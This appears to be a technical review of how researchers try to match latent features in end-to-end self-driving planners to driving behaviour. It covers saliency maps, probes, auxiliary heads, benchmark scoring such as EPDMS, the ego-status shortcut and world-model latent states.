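# Interpretability of end-to-end autonomous driving models: can learned latent features be matched to driving behaviour?

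## End-to-end driving models and what it means to match a feature to behaviour

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a planned path or control commands for a car. Engineers train its parts together to drive well, without specifying what each part should compute. Between input and output, the network produces long lists of numbers that summarise the scene in a form that nobody designed or labelled. Interpretability researchers try to match these numbers to things a person would recognise, such as a red light, a van ahead or a decision to brake.

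### From separate modules to one network

The older design is a pipeline. Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects and lanes, prediction software estimates where each object will move, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Each module outputs its results in a format that engineers fixed in advance. If such a car hits the back of a stopped van, an investigator can check the log to see whether the perception software listed the van and at what distance, whether the prediction software estimated that it would move off, and whether the planner chose a bad path despite correct data. Engineers can also test each module alone.

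*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, says that modular design helps with interpretability and debugging, but that research has moved away from it because a single network scales more easily and needs fewer human labels for intermediate concepts. A single network is harder to inspect, however. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) points out that it lacks the clear interfaces that made it possible to test each module, and that engineers then try to fix errors by repeatedly selecting data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses. After the same crash, the log of an end-to-end model would contain the images, a great many unlabelled numbers and a path.

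Some end-to-end models also output a map of occupied space or the predicted motion of other vehicles. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these outputs give clues about how the model represents the scene, but find that they offer little insight into its inner workings. One branch of a network can map a van correctly while the branch that plans the path relies on other information.

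Cars with end-to-end learned planners already carry passengers. The British company Wayve, which describes its technology as based on end-to-end AI, launched supervised rides in London with Uber in September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the law requires a human on board because the cars run under private hire licences. Britain's permit route for driverless services was still unused. Mercedes-Benz has signed a production deal to put Wayve's system into its cars within two years, according to *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026). Within hours of the London launch, Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road for paying customers in Austin, Texas, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. The absence of a driver does not by itself show that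 one learned network plans the path.

### One decision inside a trajectory-scoring planner

Many current planners generate or store a set of candidate paths for the next few seconds, called trajectory proposals, and score them against each other. The Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS), which Gagvani and colleagues built for their interpretability work, is small enough to follow step by step through an example, such as a car approaching a stopped van.

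A vision transformer network divides the front-camera image into patches and computes a list of 384 numbers for each, producing 1,024 lists in total. Separately, the model receives the ego status, meaning the car's position, velocity and acceleration over the past four seconds, plus a route instruction (straight, left or right). A learned linear map turns these 99 numbers into one vector of 384.

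This vector then passes through four transformer blocks. Each block adds information from the image patches, using learned weights that set how much each patch contributes. The vector at first summarises only the car's own motion and route, but by the end it also summarises the scene. The result is called the latent vector, and any information about the van has to pass through its 384 numbers to reach the rest of the planner.

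A small network converts the latent vector into 50 sequences of accelerations and turning rates, and simple equations of motion convert each sequence into positions at quarter-second steps over five seconds. Some of these proposed paths may stop short of the van, while others may brake late or swing around it. A second small network uses the latent vector to estimate how far each proposal lies from the path the human driver took, and the model selects the proposal with the lowest estimate. In a vehicle, a controller would follow the start of that path until the next plan arrived. When Gagvani and colleagues ranked the 50 proposals from lowest to highest true error, the selected one came 16.7th on average, so the list typically held better paths.

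Larger planners vary this scheme. DrivoR, which Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) present in *Driving on Registers*, compresses four camera views into 64 vectors. It encodes each finished proposal afresh before scoring it, so the scorer receives no leftover information from the generating stage. It predicts six sub-scores for qualities such as safety and comfort, which a user can reweight without retraining. GTRS, which Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) present in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, scores a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories plus 100 generated for the current scene. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) explains the reason for combining them: a fixed list is too coarse for fine adjustments, while a few generated proposals cover too little of the range of possible paths.

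The difference affects what a latent vector describes. SMTS has one vector per scene. In GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard analysed the vectors just before the scoring stage, where the model has one for each proposal. A feature named "van ahead" may therefore describe a van in the way of that particular path, not just a van in the scene.

In this literature, a feature is any part of the latent space that researchers might be able to name. It can be a single number, a block of numbers or, most often, a direction. If $h$ is the latent vector and $w$ is a direction with the same number of entries, the feature's strength is $w \cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i$. Researchers look for directions because single numbers in a network often respond to several unrelated things. They usually find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the latent vector as a sum of a few directions from a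 learned dictionary.

### How researchers score the driving

An open-loop test gives the model a recorded moment and compares its planned path with the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, and each plan changes the next input. Errors can build up because a car that has drifted half a metre gets camera views that are not in the human driver's recording.

The simplest open-loop measure is average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between planned and recorded positions:

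$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, $y_t$ is the recorded position, and $T$ is the number of steps. SMTS reaches 1.40 m on Waymo's data, compared with 1.48 m for GTRS and 1.49 m for DrivoR after retraining on the same samples.

If the human driver passed the van and the model plans to wait behind it, the displacement error is large even though both choices may be safe. A low error can also mislead. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that a small network given only the car's own motion, with no camera input, reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes, an older dataset in which about 75% of the scenarios are trivial straight driving. A planner with a low error may therefore make little use of the scene, which matters for interpretability because a feature that seems to track the van may be tracking the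 car's own falling speed.

The experiments repeatedly use three datasets and benchmarks. nuPlan is a large annotated collection of real driving with a simulator for closed-loop tests. NAVSIM selects difficult moments from nuPlan recordings and simulates each planned path for four seconds on a bird's-eye map of the scene. The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in total, showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving.

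NAVSIM's second version uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) set out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Four checks multiply a weighted average of five other sub-scores:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,(\text{TTC}+\text{EP})+2\,(\text{EC}+\text{HC}+\text{LK})}{16}$$

Three papers on newer planners, *MORE* (2026), *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) and *DriveWLA* (2026), between them define the sub-scores in plain terms:

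| Sub-score | Role | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions (NC) | multiplier: 0, ½ or 1 | The car causes no collision; hitting a static object costs less |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | multiplier: 0 or 1 | The whole car stays on the drivable surface |
| Driving direction compliance (DDC) | multiplier: 0, ½ or 1 | The car does not drive against the lane direction |
| Traffic light compliance (TLC) | multiplier: 0 or 1 | The car does not run a red light |
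| Ego progress (EP) | weight 5 | Distance along the route, relative to a safe upper bound from a rule-based planner |
| Time to collision (TTC) | weight 5 | A safety margin remains if the car holds its speed and heading |
| Lane keeping (LK) | weight 2 | The car does not stay far from the centre line for long; off at intersections |
| History comfort (HC) | weight 2 | The plan continues the car's previous motion smoothly |
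| Extended comfort (EC) | weight 2 | Successive plans agree with each other |

A plan scores (3 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 0)/16 = 0.75 if it makes only 60% of the reference progress and differs sharply from the previous plan but passes every other check. The same plan scores zero if one corner of the car leaves the drivable area.

Two further rules affect how to read published scores. If the human driver in the recording scored zero on any sub-score except extended comfort, the evaluator sets the model's value for that sub-score to one. This avoids penalising a model that briefly enters the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, though Cao and colleagues concede that it could also hide real failures. The official test set, navhard, has two stages, the first with 450 real moments and the second with 5,462 synthetic views from positions the car might have reached four seconds later. The final score is the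 real-moment score times a weighted average over the synthetic views, with the most weight on views close to where the model's own plan ends. The second stage approximates the drift of a closed-loop test with an average of 13 planner runs per scenario, compared with 80 in nuPlan's simulator.

The substitution works fairly well, at least within simulation. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between a reduced version of the two-stage score and nuPlan's closed-loop score, while displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. They do not claim a correlation with performance on real roads. On their March 2026 leaderboard, DrivoR scored 54.5 out of 100 and a car that held its velocity constant scored 11.4.

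Scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) reports two-stage results on navhard but one-stage results on the older test set, navtest. Two-stage scoring lowers a score because it multiplies it by a second number below one. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses an asterisk to mark scores from a version of the evaluator that predates a fix to the human-driver rule.

### Four senses of "matched"

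Researchers who report that a feature matches a driving behaviour can mean anything from a loose association to a full explanation. Suppose the car in the scene with the van stops behind it, and a researcher has found a feature in the planner and named it "vehicle ahead".

The weakest claim is that the feature varies with the behaviour, so that it is strong when the car stops behind vehicles and weak otherwise. Gagvani and colleagues found groups of SMTS features that tend to be active together. One group is most active when the car is going straight and is slow or stationary. In that group's 50 most typical scenes, the mean speed was 1.04 standard deviations below average. Such a group would fit the van scene, but it would fit a red light equally well. It could also fit a slow car on an empty road, because the model receives the car's own speed as an input.

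A stronger claim is that someone can read the behaviour, or its cause, from the feature in scenes that were not used to find it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to recover a chosen quantity, such as the distance to the van, from the latent vector. High accuracy alone does not show that the planner uses that quantity. Gagvani and colleagues recovered the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes by noting which group of features was most active, but the route instruction is one of the model's inputs. The result shows that the instruction is still present in an orderly form at the last block, but not what the planner does with it. Similarly, the distance to the van could be readable from the latent vector even if something else causes the stop.

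Intervening on a feature can test whether it affects driving as its label suggests. If a feature is correctly labelled "vehicle ahead", strengthening it on an empty road should shorten the planned path, and removing it when the car is behind a van should lengthen the path. The test is most informative for a feature that already responds to vans, since pushing an arbitrary direction far enough might also make a planner brake. Evidence for this kind of match is modest so far. Gagvani and colleagues edited images to turn a light red or add a stop sign or a pedestrian, recorded how each feature responded, and then amplified the same features directly. Braking changed in the direction predicted from the image edit in 61% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, or roughly 3% of the variance.

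A feature's name also implies which outputs it should not affect. GTRS has a separate output for each sub-score, so Motzkus and Bernhard could trace which outputs its "car ahead" features influence. For paths likely to hit the car in front, the influence on the collision and time-to-collision outputs rose substantially, as the name suggests. But the same features affected every output, including traffic light compliance, probably because a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. A van that stops halfway down a street could therefore change the traffic-light score even when no light is in sight. The name "car ahead" describes only part of the features' effect on the planner.

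The strongest claim is that a set of named features together accounts for the decision. For the van scene, the set might be "vehicle ahead", "gap closing", "no room to pass" and "route straight on". A researcher would have to show that these features still produce the stop when everything unnamed in the latent vector is held at its average, and that they produce the right new path when the van pulls away. Motzkus and Bernhard regard a complete dictionary, with a clear meaning for every feature, as "generally not feasible". Without one, an engineer can show that "vehicle ahead" contributed to the stop but still not know whether the unnamed part of the latent vector would have prevented the stop if the van had been a different colour or a metre further to the left.

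## Heat maps, decoded scenes and probes: information that is present but may not be used

The earliest attempts to explain end-to-end driving models focused on the camera image rather than the latent vector. A saliency map, or heat map, scores each pixel by its importance to the model's output. If a car brakes behind a van and the van's pixels score highly, an engineer may conclude that the van caused the braking. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how the scores were produced.

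### From the steering output back to the pixels

The simplest score is a gradient. If $S(x)$ is the steering command that a model computes from image $x$, the map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

and each entry estimates how much the steering would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The estimate holds only for small changes. A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, because the output has levelled off and a little more brightness makes no difference. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, add up the gradients along a series of images that runs from a blank baseline to the real picture.

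Other methods pass scores back through the network layer by layer. Researchers at NVIDIA built one such method for PilotNet, a network that Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) introduced in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. PilotNet turns the image from one front camera into a steering command, and nobody explicitly trained it to detect the outline of the road. Its five convolutional layers produce feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Three fully connected layers then turn the last of these maps into the steering command.

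*VisualBackProp* (2016) averages the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, enlarges the result to the size of the layer below, and multiplies it by that layer's average. It repeats this down to the image, so only areas where every layer was active keep high scores. It runs in real time, about ten times faster than layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes the output's score backwards through the network.

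PilotNet's heat maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars, roadside grass and, on a road without painted lanes, the cars parked along its edge. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) also tested whether these regions control the steering. The researchers shifted the highlighted regions sideways in 200 images while leaving the background in place, then did the reverse. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is decent evidence that the highlighted regions control the steering, but it supports broad zones more than single objects, because the researchers first widened every region by 30 pixels.

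Another limitation, noted in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), is that the method ignores the fully connected layers, which in PilotNet do much of the computation that determines the steering angle. Two networks with identical convolutional layers would get identical maps even if one steered left where the other steered right.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, put the map inside the network. Their model divides the image into 200 cells and computes a weight for each:

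$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp f(x_i, h)}{\sum_{j}\exp f(x_j, h)}$$

Here $x_i$ holds the features of cell $i$, $h$ is the network's memory of earlier frames, and $f$ is a small learned function. The weights, known as attention, add up to one and multiply the features before they reach the steering output. Adding attention did not reduce steering accuracy. On one dataset the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, versus 2.54 for the same image network without attention.

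In Kim and Canny's tests, most regions highlighted in the raw attention map did not affect the steering, even though the attention weights take part in the calculation. They grouped the highlighted cells into blobs, blacked out each blob in the image and measured the loss of accuracy. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious. Their explanation is that attention has to let through anything that might be relevant, such as bushes in the part of the image where road signs often stand, and later layers then discard most of it.

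### Maps that survive a broken model

A map can also look right just because it traces the objects in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this, using image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

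Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which takes gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients fell in between: the signs of the scores were scrambled, but the object's outline stayed visible, so a viewer could still have taken the map for a real explanation. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced images strikingly similar to the maps from some of these methods. Lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars all have strong edges, and a driver should notice them too, so a plausible map of a road scene is weak evidence of what the model uses.

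Passing both tests rules out only one kind of failure. The usual next step is to remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes, but this has problems too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI models, reviews work showing that the result depends on the size of the removed patches and on what replaces them. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing removal tests often cannot reliably distinguish the maps of established methods from random ones. Kim and Canny's percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain and could be too high or too low. An unusual object like a black patch may itself disturb the steering, and blacking out the left lane line may change nothing because the right one is enough.

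Even a faithful heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the output. Bright pixels on the van don't show whether the network used its distance, its brake lights or the fact that something dark fills the lane. The features "vehicle ahead" and "gap closing" would highlight the same pixels, and "no room to pass" depends on the empty space beside the van, which may not be highlighted at all.

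Heat maps may still be useful as a warning signal without anyone having to interpret them. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three planners that take six camera views. They searched for the image patches that best reproduce the planned path when kept alone and change it most when removed. They then measured how concentrated each map was overall, within each camera and across cameras. These three numbers predicted, with an AUROC of 0.77, whether the planned path would overlap a recorded obstacle. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collision case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The number and layout of objects in the scene gave only 0.55 to 0.64. Each map took between about three and 21 minutes to compute, so for now the method is a tool for sorting recordings.

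### Training a network to have tidier maps

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, changed the training instead of the explanation. They started from TCP, a model that drives with one front camera, and added a diversity loss that pushes each feature map to concentrate on its own part of the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\max_{l}\ \hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$$

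The term $\hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the share of feature map $l$'s activity at position $(i,j)$, scaled down if the map is weak overall. In an example with two equally active maps and two positions, each map has 0.9 of its activity at one position and 0.1 at the other. If both maps peak at the same position, the sum of the maxima is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If they peak at different positions, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the loss is lower. The sum is also 1.0 if both maps spread their activity evenly, so minimising the loss encourages maps to be localised as well as different from each other.

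On test routes in the CARLA simulator, the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100. On CARLA's public leaderboard, it rose from 58.6 for the researchers' own copy of TCP to 70.7, which ranked fourth among 31 entries. Red-light violations on the test routes fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. The gain in driving score depends heavily on the weight of the new loss. Four of the six weights that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tried gave a lower score than unmodified TCP.

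The evidence for better interpretability is thinner. The researchers drew heat maps with EigenCam, which displays the dominant pattern of activity in the image encoder's last layer without using the steering output. They then compared the highlighted area $S$ with the area $G$ occupied by pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights:

| Measure | Formula | TCP | With diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
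| Ground truth coverage: share of the objects that the map highlights | $\lvert G\cap S\rvert/\lvert G\rvert$ | 0.06–0.09 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Saliency coverage: share of the map that lies on the objects | $\lvert G\cap S\rvert/\lvert S\rvert$ | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Intersection over union | $\lvert G\cap S\rvert/\lvert G\cup S\rvert$ | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn emphasise the first row, but a map can cover more of the objects just by being larger. If coverage triples while precision stays the same, the map's area must have roughly tripled. In their supplementary results, the overlap between the map and the road surface rose from 1–2% to 30–41%, which fits this reading. They reasonably argue that a good driver uses much more of the scene than these objects. The low precision is therefore understandable, but this doesn't make the map a better guide to what caused a given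 decision.

A second test correlated the amount of highlighting with the steering. With the diversity loss, the correlations for the model's two steering outputs were 0.122 and 0.186, or about 1.5% and 3.5% of the variance. For TCP, the unmodified model, they were −0.223 and −0.060. The researchers interpret the change from negative to positive as a sign of better focus, but on the first output TCP's highlighting was more closely related to its steering. The paper also links better interpretability to fewer infractions. Both came from the same change in training, however, so one may not have caused the other.

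### Decoded scenes and the planner behind them

Engineers can also train the network to display its view of the scene. An auxiliary output, or head, is a branch that turns shared internal features into something a person can check, such as detected vehicles, lane lines, occupied space or forecast motion. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the usual training objective, in which $\beta$ sets how much planning counts relative to perception:

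$$L = L_{\text{perception}} + \beta\, L_{\text{planning}}$$

ST-P3 (2022) and UniAD (2023) made this design well known. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026) describes how ST-P3 connects scene and path through a learned cost volume, which assigns a cost to being at each place at each future moment. These costs affect which path is chosen because they rank the candidates, but a high cost does not reveal which object produced it. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD as a single network that organises detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy and planning around the final plan. If a car running UniAD hit a stopped van, the log could show a box around the van, its track, its forecast motion and the space it filled. Some driving world models offer a similar view by decoding their latent state into a bird's-eye mask.

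UniAD's planner can also learn to use parts of the shared features that no head decodes, so the model's decoded outputs may be a less complete record than the similar-looking log of an old modular pipeline.

UniAD's final path depends explicitly on the occupancy it displays. After the network has planned a path, a separate optimisation step moves it away from space that the occupancy head marks as filled. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, measured the effect on nuScenes, the older dataset dominated by straight driving. The step cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of crossing the road boundary from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it does not account for the kerb.

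Elsewhere the dependence is learned, and the evidence suggests that it is uneven. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites PARA-Drive, a study of such architectures, which found that planning is more sensitive to some upstream modules than to others and that engineers can remove some without hurting closed-loop driving. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies a bottleneck in UniAD, whose planning head compresses the whole scene into a single vector. Even if the detection head draws a van perfectly, the van can affect the planned path only through that vector. When the researchers trained UniAD's planning head to score speeds on several criteria, the closed-loop driving score was 40.5, compared with 59.4 for a new head that has separate vectors for each criterion.

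Removing the heads from training sometimes lowers the driving score only slightly. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports that TransFuser, another planner, scored 83.6 on EPDMS with auxiliary perception training and 82.6 without it. Such a comparison cannot show which information the planner uses. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* argues that a gain in score could come from a better representation, a different ranking of the proposals, a richer set of proposals or a quirk of the evaluation.

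Deleting objects one at a time is more direct. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *CADET* with SparseDrive, a planner that holds one vector for each detected object. They replaced a vector with a neutral one, measured how far the planned path moved, and compared the result with a physical estimate of whether the object could affect the car. The average influence of an object that could affect the car was 9.5 times that of one that could not. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as far as a relevant one. So even if a display correctly showed the van and a car parked well off the route, an engineer could not tell from it which of them had moved the path.

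### Probes, and a copy that does nothing

Auxiliary heads shape the network during training. A probe leaves it alone: researchers freeze the finished model, record its latent vector $z$ in many scenes, and fit the probe to recover some quantity $p$. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{p} = w^\top z + b$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ minimise the squared error. Ridge regression, the usual choice, adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ that keeps the weights small. The score is the share of variance that the probe explains in scenes it was not fitted on:

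$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (p_n-\hat{p}_n)^2}{\sum_n (p_n-\bar{p})^2}$$

A high $R^2$ from a probe is hard to interpret without controls. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the fit on random vectors to check that the procedure doesn't produce a good score by itself. It also fits a small nonlinear network, because if this scores much higher than the linear probe, the information is present but not linearly readable. Motzkus and Bernhard keep entire driving logs out of the fitting data, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, subtract the score of a probe on the raw input to isolate what the network has made easier to read.

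None of these controls shows that the planner uses the quantity, as a two-number example makes clear. Suppose the latent vector contains $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The car's acceleration depends only on the first, so that $a = -z_1$, where $z_1$ might stand for how fast the gap to the van is closing. The second number is an imperfect copy that nothing downstream reads:

$$z_2 = 0.9\,z_1 + 0.44\,\varepsilon$$

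Here $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance 1, and the correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 0.9. The best linear probe on $z_2$ is $\hat{z}_1 = 0.9\,z_2$, which explains $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the variance in both $z_1$ and the car's acceleration. A researcher could fairly report that closing speed and braking are both readable from $z_2$. But if we raise $z_2$ by one unit and leave $z_1$ alone, the probe's estimate of closing speed goes up by 0.9 and the car's behaviour doesn't change.

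Giving the probe both numbers does not fully solve the problem. Without a penalty, a probe for $z_1$ would put all its weight on $z_1$. With a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ added to the average squared error, the weights become 0.725 on $z_1$ and 0.225 on $z_2$, because spreading weight over two correlated numbers makes the penalty smaller. Almost a quarter of the total weight falls on $z_2$, which has no effect on the car. Finding out which number affects the car requires changing the numbers inside the network and measuring the planned path.

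In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found this kind of gap in small models that answer questions about traffic images. They made sets of simulated images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and fitted probes at every layer. The presence of an object was linearly readable from the middle of the image encoder to the last layer, though less so for more distant objects. The direction the object faced was often not linearly readable at all. In some cases the probe separated the images well but the model still answered the question wrongly, which the researchers call a cognitive failure. These models answered questions rather than planned paths, but the results show that information can be present in a network's last layer without being used correctly.

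### The ego-status shortcut

The largest known case in driving concerned the whole camera image. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera input on the nuScenes dataset. It received only 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its average path error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based planner, and 1.03 m for UniAD. VAD had a slightly lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the researchers note that the difference is two or three samples out of 4,819. They call their network an impractical toy that could not drive on a real road.

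The comparison was somewhat generous to the toy, since its input included the path that the human driver had just taken. Li and colleagues removed that history and still got 0.35 m. (Error figures for the same planner differ between papers, partly because ST-P3 and VAD calculate them differently from UniAD, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) observes.) They then corrupted the inputs of VAD itself, in the version that feeds ego status to the planner:

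| Input to VAD | Path error | Collision rate | Object detection score | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Images with simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 29.1 | 13.0 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Normal images, reported speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Normal images, reported speed zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 45.5 | 47.0 |

When VAD was given blank images, its detection and map heads failed completely, but its average path error grew by only nine centimetres. When it was given a false speed, the heads decoded the scene as accurately as before, but the planned path was off by metres. In both cases, the decoded scene was a misleading guide to the quality of the plan. The plan did depend somewhat on the images, since the rate of crossing the road boundary rose from 2.5% to 3.7% when they were blank. Because most of the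 driving was straight, the average error also hides the moments when the images matter most.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern inside their own simple planner. Without ego status, its bird's-eye features were most active in the area ahead of the car. With ego status, activity was concentrated close around the car and often behind it, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned almost nothing useful from the images. Adding a map-reading task to the version without ego status increased its average path error from 0.55 m to 0.96 m but cut collisions on turns from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns made up only 13% of the test scenes, so the change scored worse on the benchmark even though it helped where the road was harder to interpret.

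Path error is also a poor way to detect the opposite fault, reliance on the wrong objects. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant objects that had been influencing SparseDrive, its open-loop scores on nuScenes changed by less than 0.1 m.

Later benchmarks made the shortcut much less effective. On NAVSIM's difficult moments, a car that holds its velocity scores far below the leading planners. Bench2Drive tests planners in closed loop, where a model that ignores a stopped van will hit it. The review *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators. This change helps feature studies, because a planner that scores well on these tests must be using the scene in some way.

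Good closed-loop driving does not show which information the planner uses, or when. Jeon and colleagues trained driving policies on up to 80,000 recorded scenes, using lists of vehicles and map data as input instead of camera images. Their best policy, trained by trial and error in simulation, covered 99% of the distance to its goals on average. When they randomly removed other vehicles from the test scenes, driving got worse once the car was alone on the road, although an empty road should be easier. They also trained probes to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Before collisions, the signal for the vehicle the car was about to hit became clearly concentrated only in the final second, too late to avoid the crash.

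## Training the latent vector to predict the future

Heat maps and probes examine a driving network after training. Some researchers instead change what the network learns, by training its latent vector to predict how the scene will develop. They reason that predicting the scene takes much the same information as driving. To predict the view one second ahead, for example, the latent vector must encode that the van in front is stationary and how fast the gap is closing, while the lettering on the van's doors hardly matters. The prediction must also account for the car's own action, because the gap closes faster if the car holds its speed than if it brakes. A model that learns to make such predictions is called a driving world model.

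Papers on these models often fail to separate three claims: that learning to predict makes a planner drive better, that it makes relevant information (such as the distance to a van) easier to read from the latent vector, and, most ambitiously, that it gives single features a meaning a person can name. Each claim needs its own evidence. A planner may drive better simply because an extra task lets it learn more from each recording, and a probe may recover the distance to the van from hundreds of numbers together even though no single feature represents it.

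### A latent state that can redraw the scene

In *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020) trained a car by trial and error in the CARLA simulator. The car receives a front-camera image and a bird's-eye image showing its laser scanner's measurements and the route. After each pair of images, the model updates a latent state of 288 numbers that summarises what the car has observed. A small network called the policy turns the latent state into control commands.

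For time step $t$, let $z_t$ be the latent state, $x_t$ the sensor images and $a_t$ the action. Let $m_t$ be the mask, a simple bird's-eye drawing of the drivable area, the lane markings, the route, the surrounding vehicles and the car itself. Training should make the recorded images and masks as probable as possible under the model, but an exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of latent states. Chen and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound:

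$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau+1}\log p(x_t\mid z_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{\tau+1}\log p(m_t\mid z_t)-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_1\mid x_1)\,\Vert\,p(z_1)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,x_{t+1},a_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first sum is high when the latent state contains enough information to redraw the camera and laser images. The second is high when it contains enough information to draw the mask. The simulator supplies the correct mask during training. The third term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, to keep the first latent state of a sequence close to a general starting distribution. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

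The last sum concerns prediction. The distribution $p$ is the model's estimate of the next latent state from the previous state and the action alone, and $q$ is its estimate after it receives the new images. The sum is large whenever the new images change the estimate a lot. For example, if the latent state contained the van's position but not the car's own speed, every new frame would show the van closer than predicted. The sum becomes smaller if the model predicts better, but also if the latent state leaves out whatever is hard to predict. The first two sums discourage such omissions.

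A separate part of the bound trains the policy $\pi$ by maximising $\sum_t [\,r(z_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid z_t)\,]$. The reward $r$ adds the forward speed, subtracts 200 for a collision and subtracts smaller amounts for speeding, leaving the lane and sharp steering. The second term favours policies that keep varying their actions.

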